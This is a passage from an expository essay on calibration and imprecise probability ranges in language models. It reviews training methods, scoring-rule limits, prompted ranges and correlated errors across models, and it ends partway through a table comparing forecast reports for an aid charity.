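Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that a reader can answer only by combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tried the trained models on six other question sets.

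| Reward in post-training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on the familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

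Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a more direct method in *ConfTuner*. After the model answers, they read off the probability that it will state its confidence as each of the 101 tokens from "0" to "100". They calculate the Brier penalty for each token, average the penalties weighted by those probabilities, and train the model to reduce the average. On HotpotQA, this cut the calibration error of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.48 to 0.04. A Qwen model improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42.

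One obstacle is that models start out stating only a few numbers, such as the multiples of 5 that Terranova and colleagues observed. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model generates, so a model that never states 35% will never learn when 35% is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models keep to a few numbers throughout training with calibration rewards. It proposes first training the model on examples spread evenly over the whole scale.

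Other recent methods change when or how the model states its number. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the confidence separately from the answer, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after it reasons. The difference between the two shows how much the reasoning changed the estimate, which is loosely related to resilience. But the target for each figure is still a success rate, and none of the rewards depends on how much evidence the model had.

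### What calibration cannot see

Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions. A hundred ask whether a particular toss of a fair coin will land heads. The other hundred ask about obscure facts the model has no information about, such as whether one lake is deeper than another. The model gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and "yes" turns out to be correct for half the questions in each group.

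| | 100 coin questions | 100 obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 50% | 50% |
| Share that are true | 50% | 50% |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Penalty for someone who knew all there was to know beforehand | 0.25 | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on both groups. As the last row shows, research could remove the whole penalty for the lakes but none of the penalty for the coins. Neither the calibration error nor the score depends on that row, so a developer who looked only at those two measures couldn't tell the groups apart.

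Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance, like the coin's, aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from ignorance, like the lakes', epistemic. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model states a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, or it may be clear but of a kind the model has not learned to read. If half of the patients with this prediction need casts, the model is calibrated either way.

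Extending calibration to ranges doesn't solve the problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of true claims lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A model that gave 40% to 60% for each of the hundred lakes would pass if between 40 and 60 of the claims were true. But a model that gave 0% to 100% for everything would always pass, so rewarding only this kind of calibration wouldn't encourage ranges of a useful width.

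### Why ordinary training shrinks a range to a point

The randomised rule in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* rewards honest ranges from forecasters who follow the announced procedure. Developers could train a model with a similar rule by letting it report a set of probabilities, drawing one at random and applying the Brier penalty to that one. A few lines of algebra suggest that the model would then learn to report a single probability instead of a set.

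Consider a large group of training cases that the model cannot tell apart, so that it has to report the same set for all of them. Let f be the share of these cases in which the claim is true, and let q be the probability drawn from the set. For any particular q, the same algebra as for the rain forecast gives an average penalty of

(q − f)² + f(1 − f).

Averaging over the random draws as well gives

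E[(q − f)²] + f(1 − f),

where E stands for the average over draws. The model's report has no effect on the second term. The first term is zero only if every draw equals f, so training pushes the whole set towards that one point.

For example, if f is 0.4 and the model reports the range 0.2 to 0.6, with the scorer equally likely to draw any value in it, the average penalty is about 0.253. Reporting 0.4 alone lowers it to 0.240. The forecaster in the randomised scheme avoids this pressure toward a single number because she judges each draw with the matching member of her own credal set. Training has no equivalent step, because the outcomes in the data don't depend on which number the scorer draws.

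Li and colleagues prove a special case of this result for ConfTuner. The model could spread its probability across the 101 confidence tokens, but its average penalty is lowest when it puts all the probability on the token nearest to the true success rate. This is an advantage for their purpose because they want a single reliable percentage.

Training on data from several sources could preserve a range, but only if the two ends of the range have different targets. Suppose again that 20% of patients return within a month at one hospital and 60% at another, and that the model sees equal numbers of records from each without knowing which is which. Ordinary training leads it to report 0.4. If developers instead minimise the penalty at whichever hospital has the higher penalty, it will report 0.5. Spreading out the draws still wouldn't help, because it adds to the penalty at both hospitals. To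 get a range of 0.2 to 0.6, the developers would have to train one output on the first hospital's records and another on the second's.

*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) proposes training a model for many attitudes to risk at once, from minimising the average penalty across sources to minimising the worst. The user can choose among them later, which a single prediction would not allow. With the two hospitals and the Brier penalty, though, the predictions would run only from 0.4 to 0.5, so they do not show the full range of return rates.

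A related method, CreDRO, needs no labelled sources. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes training ten networks on the same data. One network trains only on the half of each batch with the largest penalties, another trains on the whole batch, and the rest train on fractions in between. The lowest and highest probabilities from the ten networks form the range. Training doesn't eliminate this range because each network is scored on its own single prediction, and no penalty applies to the distance between predictions.

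The designer still strongly influences the width of the range. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which introduced CreDRO, starts at half of the batch by default, to represent a moderate difference between the training data and later cases. It reports that performance is not very sensitive to this setting. But the ranges measure how much predictions change when training concentrates on hard cases, which is only indirectly related to the amount of evidence. If two hospitals with ten records each happened to have the same return rate, a range based on their disagreement would be narrow despite the thin evidence.

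### Scoring a distribution over probabilities

Some researchers train networks to make second-order predictions, which are probability distributions over probabilities. For a coin, the network might report a beta distribution for the chance of heads, as a sharp Bayesian would. But training these networks has much the same problem.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines methods that average an ordinary penalty over the distribution a network reports. It shows that this average is lowest when the distribution is an infinitely narrow peak. The peak is at 0.75 whether the data are 3 heads in 4 tosses or 300 heads in 400, so the network ends up "pretending full certainty" however little data it was trained on.

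Designers often add a second penalty for moving away from a flat distribution. With the right weight, this penalty reproduces Bayesian learning from a flat prior, so 3 heads in 4 tosses give Beta(4,2) instead of a peak. The larger the weight, the more uncertainty the network reports from the same tosses. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning to represent ignorance requires a prior, which partly determines how much ignorance the network reports.

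For a claim that is simply true or false, there is a short argument that even a cleverer penalty could not remove the need for the prior. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails but thinks these equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 50% on the next toss, so they expect the same penalty for any given report. A report that is best for one is therefore also best for the other, and if their honest reports differ, no rule can make each one's honest report her only best choice.

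*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a longer argument. A penalty is proper if honesty is at least tied for best, and the paper's theorem is that no penalty meeting either of two conditions is proper. The theorem is too strong. One of the conditions is that the penalty changes smoothly and is smaller exactly when the average probability given to the actual outcome is higher. The Brier score of the average probability meets this condition and is proper. But it gives the two forecasters above the same penalty for either report, so it gives them no incentive to be honest about the spread, and the practical conclusion still holds.

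The underlying problem, as Bengs and colleagues explain, is that the prediction is about a chance, but the data contain only outcomes. There is also no agreed standard for how wide a distribution should be. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares trained networks with a reference distribution, which by the paper's own account depends on choices such as the kind of model and how it is trained.

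### Two outcomes per case

The most promising reply to these results is to collect more than one outcome for each case. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest asking two doctors to judge each X-ray independently. If the scans are ambiguous, the doctors will often disagree, whereas on clear scans they will agree even if the model can't tell what they will say. The same test separates the two groups in the 200-question example:

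| | Both true | Both false | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tosses of each fair coin | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two independent checks of each obscure fact | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An ordinary strictly proper score can train a model to predict these pairs, because each pair is an observable outcome. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) let a model see one answer while it predicts the other, and measure how much it "cheats" by using the answer it saw. Seeing the first toss of a fair coin doesn't help to predict the second. If seeing one check of a fact changes the model's prediction for the next, the model still had something to learn. This test is a version of the second question that showed how resilient a forecaster's 50% was.

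In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) work out how many pairs a developer needs to check whether a model's reported spread matches the real variation in chances. After they add a little random noise to the model's outputs, the error of their estimate shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred times as many pairs make the error about ten times smaller. They also use the pairs to correct a model's spread after training.

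These results support the case for sharp probabilities, because they show that one probability function over pairs of outcomes can distinguish chance from ignorance, and that training can reward a model for getting it right. But many questions with thin evidence concern events that happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues concede that this is true of a patient's health outcome, and it is also true of a ceasefire. A model could apply what it learned from repeatable cases to single ones, but nobody could check the results in the same way.

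A weaker test needs only one outcome per case. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases for which it reports the same distribution, the share of true claims equals that distribution's average. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because the share must match the average separately for distributions with the same average but different spreads. Yet a model could pass by reporting a wide distribution averaging 50% for every fair coin and exactly 50% for every obscure fact, since half of the claims in each group would be true.

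Reported spreads can also be too small in ways that are hard to detect. Many methods estimate ignorance by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such methods miss any error the networks share, and so understate the uncertainty due to ignorance and overstate the uncertainty due to chance.

### Does a single number misstate ignorance?

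A defender of single numbers can reply that a best estimate isn't meant to describe the evidence behind it. A surveyor who says a wall is four metres long hasn't said whether she measured it or judged by eye. Likewise, a model that answers "50%" when asked for a probability has answered correctly for both the coin and the lakes, and a user who also wants to know how much evidence there is can ask.

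For many purposes, a user doesn't need to know how imprecise a probability is. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, cites a 1989 result by David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen. They showed that such a system should ignore any imprecision in its probabilities and use their averages when processing a single patient. Hoarau similarly proves that, for epistemically calibrated models, the spread gives no further information about whether a claim is true once the average is known. Someone who maximises expected value and has one bet to make therefore loses nothing by hearing only the average, although a user who dislikes unknown chances might disagree.

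Training also strengthens the case for the number itself against Joyce's complaint that a sharp probability goes beyond thin evidence. Training on thousands of obscure claims, half of which turned out to be true, provides some evidence for a model's 50%. It adds no information about these two lakes, but the figure is now based on a frequency and not just on having no reason to prefer one answer.

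A model that lacks the relevant facts will usually get an open-ended question wrong, so its confidence must be low, not middling, to be calibrated. In the HotpotQA experiment, removing a crucial paragraph made a correct answer less likely, so the reward favoured lower confidence. Chance and ignorance are hardest to tell apart on yes-or-no questions and forecasts, where a model can be right half the time without knowing anything.

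Critics of single numbers can accept all of this and still object to how people will understand them. A user who reads "67%", the kind of figure ConfTuner trains models to state, may reasonably assume that the evidence favours it over 60% or 75%. If a weather forecaster and a fortune-teller both gave a 67% chance of rain, most people would have a view about which figure had more evidence behind it. An assistant that answers every question in the same format doesn't show users which of its figures are better supported.

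Calibration training may even remove a clue that the evidence is thin. A user who puts the same question five times to a model without this training might get answers from 30% to 70% and conclude that none of them was worth much. ConfTuner's penalty is lowest when the model gives the same figure every time. Damani and colleagues also want repeated analyses of the same answer to produce similar confidences, and they find that their trained model's usually do. More consistent answers are easier to use, but the user may take the consistency for a sign of good evidence. The loss may be small, though, because the variation may not have reflected the quality of the evidence in the first place.

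So the number isn't false, but training doesn't reward the model for saying how little evidence supports it. A reward that depends only on the stated probability and the outcome is the same whether or not the model adds "but I have almost nothing to go on".

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

A more serious objection is that the frequency a model learned in training may not apply to the question a user asks. A model might learn that claims of a certain kind are true half of the time in its training data. If users ask about a different mix of claims, the share could be 30% or 80%, and the training data may not show which. Training questions with known answers are also likely to differ most from the questions on which evidence is thin.

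Calibration weakened when the questions changed. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on that set and 0.21 on the six others, though the second figure was still less than half that of the model trained only for correctness. On the unfamiliar sets, its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%. When they trained a model on mathematics instead, the error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. Training it briefly on worked examples first reduced the error elsewhere to 0.18, but accuracy on those questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

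ConfTuner's results vary more across question sets. The Llama model's error was 0.04 on trivia questions it had not trained on, about the same as on HotpotQA, but 0.20 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A change of topic may therefore matter less than whether the new questions are misleading in ways the old ones were not.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the gap in calibration between familiar and unfamiliar questions but has not closed it. *CALIBER* trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and reduced calibration error on trivia and graduate-level science questions, compared with the best method that used a single confidence estimate. It still describes calibration on unfamiliar questions as "challenging". In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), the main failure on unfamiliar questions was overconfidence, and one of the methods for correcting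 it lowered the models' scores on standard language tests by an average of 21 percentage points.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates models by how often their repeated answers agree. When the language of the questions changed between calibration and testing, this method had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But its mathematical guarantee no longer applies once the questions change, so a user would have to rely on the experiments.

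These models are mostly small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. The shifts are also probably mild compared with going from exam questions to forecasts of single events. A sharp Bayesian could add that a model should respond to an unfamiliar question by lowering its confidence rather than giving a range. Ranges learned from the same data would have the same weakness, unless the training sources differed from each other as much as the new questions differ from them.

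Lowering every confidence by the same rule works only if the model's confidence is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers test this by randomly pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that this figure was about 50%, no better than chance, on biomedical questions much harder than those used for calibration. The best single number is then roughly the model's overall success rate on such questions, and estimating that rate requires a sample of them with known answers.

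## Getting probability ranges out of language models

Calibration training doesn't reward a model for showing how little evidence it has, but a user can still prompt it for a range. Yang and colleagues tested several prompts for this, without training the models, in work presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. They turned the replies into uncertainty scores and checked whether the scores were higher where the models had less information.

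One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales were joint hosts, so a model with complete information about the tournament might still be uncertain whether to answer "England", "Wales" or "United Kingdom". Another model might be uncertain because it had no information about cricket. If each model gives a single probability for each answer, the two sets of numbers can look the same.

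### Four kinds of prompt

For betting prices, the model states the most it would pay for a ticket on each candidate answer. A ticket pays $1 if the answer is correct, and the prices must add up to $1. A program checks the total and asks again if it is wrong. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the prices, which is higher when the model spreads its money more evenly. Yang and colleagues use this score for uncertainty that comes from the question itself. (The instructions are slightly inconsistent, because they also tell the model that several answers may be correct. If tickets on "England" and "Wales" would both pay out, each is worth $1, and the fair prices add up to $2.)

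To get a probability range, the model is prompted for lower and upper probabilities for every candidate. The lower probabilities must add up to at most 1. The score for a single answer is the width of its range. The score for a whole list of candidates is 1 minus the sum of their lower probabilities.

Possibility values run from 0 for "impossible" to 1 for "fully plausible". They don't have to add up to a fixed total, so "England" and "Wales" can both get 1. The model also rates how plausible it is that the correct answer is missing from the list. The score is the second-highest value divided by the highest, so it is close to 1 when another answer is rated nearly as plausible as the leading one.

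The last method collects single probabilities, either from several models or from repeated runs of one model, and takes the lowest and highest as the range. If five runs gave "England" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the range would be 0.4 to 0.7.

### The letter-shifting task

To test these scores, Yang and colleagues needed a task that let them vary chance and ignorance separately. They showed GPT-5 mini pairs of letter strings and asked it to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The rule moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so "APPLE" becomes "RNCCY". They also put each output letter into lower case with a fixed probability, so the model might see "RnCCy". More examples make the rule easier to learn, but they can't help the model predict which letters will be in lower case. The researchers ignored case when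 marking the answers.

The researchers ran the task with five sets of examples and five runs on each. First they gave the model 80 examples and raised the share of lower-case letters from 0 to 50%. The entropy of the betting prices rose roughly in step with this noise, and so did an ordinary uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the model's stated confidence. The range widths hardly changed, whether the model stated the ranges or the researchers built them from repeated runs. Possibility values changed somewhat with the noise, then levelled off.

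Then they fixed the noise at 25% and varied the number of examples up to 80. With more examples, the model made fewer errors, and its stated ranges narrowed closely in line with the errors. The uncertainty score based on a single confidence value did not fall.

These results are the most direct evidence so far that a language model's probability ranges can follow the weight of evidence. The lower-case letters resemble a coin whose chances the model can learn. In both halves of the experiment, the model's stated ranges behaved as the ranges of a credal set should.

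The single confidence deserves some defence, though. By the paper's figures for four-letter strings with 25% noise, the most likely exact output is all capitals, which appears only about 32% of the time. If the model took the question to be about the exact string, it was right to stay unsure however many examples it saw. That would explain a high uncertainty score, but not why the score did not fall as the model learned the rule. A sharp Bayesian could also object that Yang and colleagues did not test a fairer comparison, in which the model gives a single probability and is then asked how far new examples would move it.

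The ranges from repeated runs were less impressive than the stated ones. They narrowed as errors fell, but remained wide, with widths between roughly 0.5 and 0.65 on the paper's graph. Ranges built from three different models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) were more useful, because their widths predicted which answers were correct much better than the average of the three models' probabilities did.

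### Questions with known answers

Yang and colleagues then used real questions, drawing 200 from each of three datasets. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. MAQA and AmbigQA contain open-ended questions, some with several correct answers. They repeated every experiment five times with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that newer versions have since replaced.

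Their main measure, AUROC, is the test that pairs right answers with wrong ones, here counting how often the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score (0.5 is chance). For questions with only one correct answer, the averages were:

| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
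| Single confidence, after listing four guesses | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Stated range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Spread over five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility values | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

With GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, the stated range and the single confidence were almost tied, at 0.862 and 0.859. The difference was smaller than the standard deviations across repeats, which were 0.008 and 0.019. With Gemini, the range led more clearly, at 0.786 against 0.733. Across all six columns, the stated range had the best average rank of the ten methods in the study.

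The range methods did not always beat the single confidence. The stated range scored slightly lower with GPT-5 on AmbigQA, and possibility values scored lower in three of the six columns. The spread over five runs was the best method in every GPT-5 column, but on AmbigQA with Gemini it scored 0.598, against 0.669 for the single confidence.

Part of the stated range's advantage may also come from prompting the model to consider alternatives, since the range prompt covers every candidate answer and the plain confidence prompt covers only one. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, improved on the plain prompt in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Compared with the four-guess prompt, the stated range improved results by about 0.02 to 0.04 with Gemini. With GPT-5, it improved them by 0.005 or less on two datasets and worsened them by 0.01 on the third.

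Betting prices best distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. When a question was ambiguous and the model might also lack knowledge, Yang and colleagues multiplied the betting score by a range score, and the product separated right answers from wrong ones better than competing methods. Asking for a range takes about as much computation as asking for a single confidence, while measuring the spread over five runs takes more because the model must answer five times.

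They also compared the answers the models chose on AmbigQA with those that several decision rules would pick. Maximin, which here selects the answer with the highest lower probability, matched the models' choices most often. The paper plots the match rates on a scale that starts at 70% but doesn't give the exact figures. The match is weak evidence that models decide by maximin, because the answer with the highest lower probability will often have the highest midpoint too. A model that has already chosen an answer may also report a high lower probability for it just to be consistent.

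### A measure that ignores the endpoints

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives the ranges 0.4 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.8 for its answers to three questions. Shrinking every range to a tenth of its width gives 0.49 to 0.51, 0.48 to 0.52 and 0.47 to 0.53. The widths stay in the same order, so the AUROC is the same. But suppose a cautious user holds a ticket that pays $100 if the third answer is correct, and someone offers her $40 for it. She would sell if the model had told her "0.2 to 0.8" and keep the ticket if it had told her "0.47 to 0.53".

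The width of a range also doesn't show where the range lies. A range from 0 to 0.2 is as narrow as one from 0.8 to 1, although the first belongs to an answer that is probably wrong. Width and position are linked in practice, since a range with a lower probability of 0.95 can be at most 0.05 wide. Narrow ranges might therefore predict right answers partly because they belong to answers the model is confident in. Testing this would require comparing answers whose ranges have the same midpoint but different widths, and the study reports no such comparison.

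When the score covers a list of candidates, it doesn't use the upper probabilities. In the local election, the lower probabilities for Ames, Boyd and Cole were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score would be 1 minus their sum, or 0.5, whatever the upper probabilities were. Yang and colleagues therefore did not check the upper probabilities for consistency. A model could give "0.1 to 0.3" for one of two possible answers and "0.2 to 0.4" for the other, even though no probability function would fit both ranges.

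Another of their tests estimates the right probabilities from how often questions and answers appear together in a large body of text, then checks whether uncertainty scores are higher where the model's probabilities are further from those estimates. The ranges did well, but this test also measures only how often the scores put a pair of questions in the right order.

The results therefore support using stated ranges to sort questions, for instance to decide which answers a person should check first. They give no reason to trust the exact endpoints. The impossibility theorems imply that an ordinary scoring rule could not have shown whether the endpoints are trustworthy.

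Models have done badly when researchers could check their stated intervals. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave 95% intervals for population statistics that contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The finding doesn't carry over directly to probability ranges, because those intervals were for quantities, but it does show that a model can produce plausible-looking endpoints without the knowledge to place them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that stated confidence may reflect a "learned communication style" rather than the model's knowledge.

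### Ranges from several fine-tuned versions

Researchers can get a range from the probabilities that several versions of a model assign to an answer, instead of relying on the model's stated estimate. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters for each of three fairly small open models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Adapters are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The five differed in size, learning rate, random starting point and the part of the network they changed, and each trained on a different random resample of the same data. The range for an answer runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the five adapted versions give it.

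The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every rival. Otherwise it presents all the answers that no rival beats by this test. The rule is cautious enough that in the local election the system would present both Ames and Boyd, even though every probability function gives Boyd the higher probability.

One of their examples shows how easily such a range can measure the wrong thing. A passage describes the special holiday meals that families prepare for Diwali, and the question asks what they make for the event. The five adapters gave these probabilities:

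| | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer begins "special" | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.029 to 0.938 |
| Answer begins "Special" | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.013 to 0.847 |
| All answers found with this meaning | 0.855 | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.776 | 0.797 | 0.776 to 1.000 |

The very wide range for "special" comes mostly from disagreement about a capital letter. After Manchingal and colleagues grouped the answers by meaning, the lower probability rose to 0.776 and the system committed to the correct answer. The upper probability is 1 because they also count the probability of every answer the search didn't generate, in case it meant the same thing. *XU-RS* (2026) traces which parts of the input make a range wide in a related kind of model, which could help developers spot problems like this one.

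Unlike Yang and colleagues, Manchingal and colleagues also tested the ranges' endpoints. They sorted multiple-choice questions into bins by the midpoint of the chosen answer's range, then checked whether the share of correct answers in each bin fell between the bin's average lower and upper probabilities. It did in 24 of 30 bins. In the other six, accuracy was below the average lower probability, so the adapters were overconfident.

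That result is less reassuring than it sounds. For each combination of model and dataset, the ranges averaged 0.40 to 0.48 in width across the bins, and accuracy can easily fall inside a range that wide. The most confident bin in each combination had a range only 0.02 to 0.04 wide and held 58% to 88% of the questions. Accuracy fell below the range in four of these six bins, including all three for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the adapters had not been trained on. It fell short by only one or two percentage points, but most ARC-Challenge questions were in bins where the range was wrong.

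The ranges did respond to evidence. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage behind a reading-comprehension question with the wrong one, the share of questions on which the system committed to an answer fell from 31–48% to 4–8%, depending on the model. Averaging the same five adapters also detected the wrong passage well, and with Qwen a score based on the average worked better than the credal one. They conclude that detecting bad evidence depends mostly on the disagreement among adapters, not on how that disagreement is scored.

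On the few questions where the adapters still agreed after the switch, their answers were right only 22% to 33% of the time. Disagreement had been a good sign that the model couldn't answer a question, but agreement here was poor evidence that an answer was correct.

### Spread that comes from the set-up

The width of such a range also depends on how many adapters the researcher trains. An extra adapter can lower the minimum or raise the maximum, but it can never narrow the range. In one test with Llama, the system committed to a first word on 39% of questions with two adapters but only 27% with five, although the evidence about the questions had not changed. Two ranges are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of adapters, and a user who is told only "0.3 to 0.7" can't tell how many there were.

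*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025), a study of story writing, has a similar problem. The researchers collected 500 writing prompts with ten human stories for each. They had four small models (GPT2-XL, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) write 100,000 more stories, using five settings for choosing the next token. For each prompt, they measured how much the stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They called the smallest convex shape containing these measurements a credal set.

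The shape contains diversity scores, not probabilities of claims, so it is not a credal set in the sense used by Levi or Joyce. The best match between a model's shape and the human one scored 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1. Garces Arias and colleagues also attribute 39% to 72% of each model's variation to "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning variation between the five settings. But the researcher picks those settings, and with only one, the epistemic share would be zero even though the model would contain no more information than before.

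Manchingal and colleagues describe disagreement among their adapters as "sensitivity to the chosen fits", which they distinguish from a complete measure of ignorance. That description also seems right for the spread in answers across repeated runs or different settings. Each kind of spread shows how much an answer depends on something the researcher varied, so it reveals ignorance only to the extent that ignorance makes the answer sensitive to that change.

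### Models that are wrong together

Versions of one model share almost everything they learned, including mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two copies of Qwen2.5 7B were trained to judge answers, with only the random seed changed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for pairs of different models. Adding the second copy to a panel contributed about a ninth as much as adding an independent judge.

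Safety training can produce the same kind of unanimity. When Manchingal and colleagues gave the Gemma adapters harmful requests, the system committed to a refusal 97% of the time, but it committed to an answer on only 38% of harmless instructions. The adapters agreed because the original model had learned to refuse, so their agreement was unrelated to the amount of evidence.

Using models from different companies is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that trend continues, ranges built from the best models will tend to be narrow even where all the models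 are wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety has a limited effect. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept about 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces that to 8.2%, because the models' individual error rates account for much of the overlap.

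Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some shared errors can be caught without knowing the right answers, by checking whether both models accept a claim and its opposite. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, this check can't distinguish their shared error from well-founded agreement.

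Averaging the models instead has its own risk, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A credal set would have kept the correct answers that the vote discarded, though users could not have told from the set alone which model to believe.

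All of these studies use questions with settled answers. For forecasts, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for single probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This is less clear evidence of shared error than it first appears, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

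In the same study, all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. A range from the lowest of their forecasts to the highest would tend to be too high, and the user couldn't detect the error from its width.

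## What an honest report of uncertainty should contain

Users need more than a bare percentage when the evidence is thin. But no ordinary scoring rule rewards an honest range, and the spread of a model's answers can come from the researcher's set-up or hide a mistake that every version shares. A good report should assert no more than the evidence supports and include all the useful information the system has. The user should be able to act on it, and someone should be able to check it later.

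### One question, four answers

Suppose an aid charity asks an AI assistant how likely a border crossing is to close in the next month. The two governments are in a dispute. The assistant can find only two earlier disputes like it, and the crossing stayed open through both. Moving supplies across early would cost the charity an extra $10,000, but if the crossing closes before the supplies are across, it will lose $50,000. Moving early therefore makes sense if the chance of closure is above 20%.

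| Report | Does it assert too much? | What does it withhold? | Can the charity act on it? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10%" | Perhaps, since two cases can't single out 10% | How little evidence there is | Yes | Yes, along with many other forecasts |
| "1% to 40%" | Less, though the endpoints are also debatable | The best guess | Not easily, because 20% lies inside the range | Hardly, because either outcome fits |
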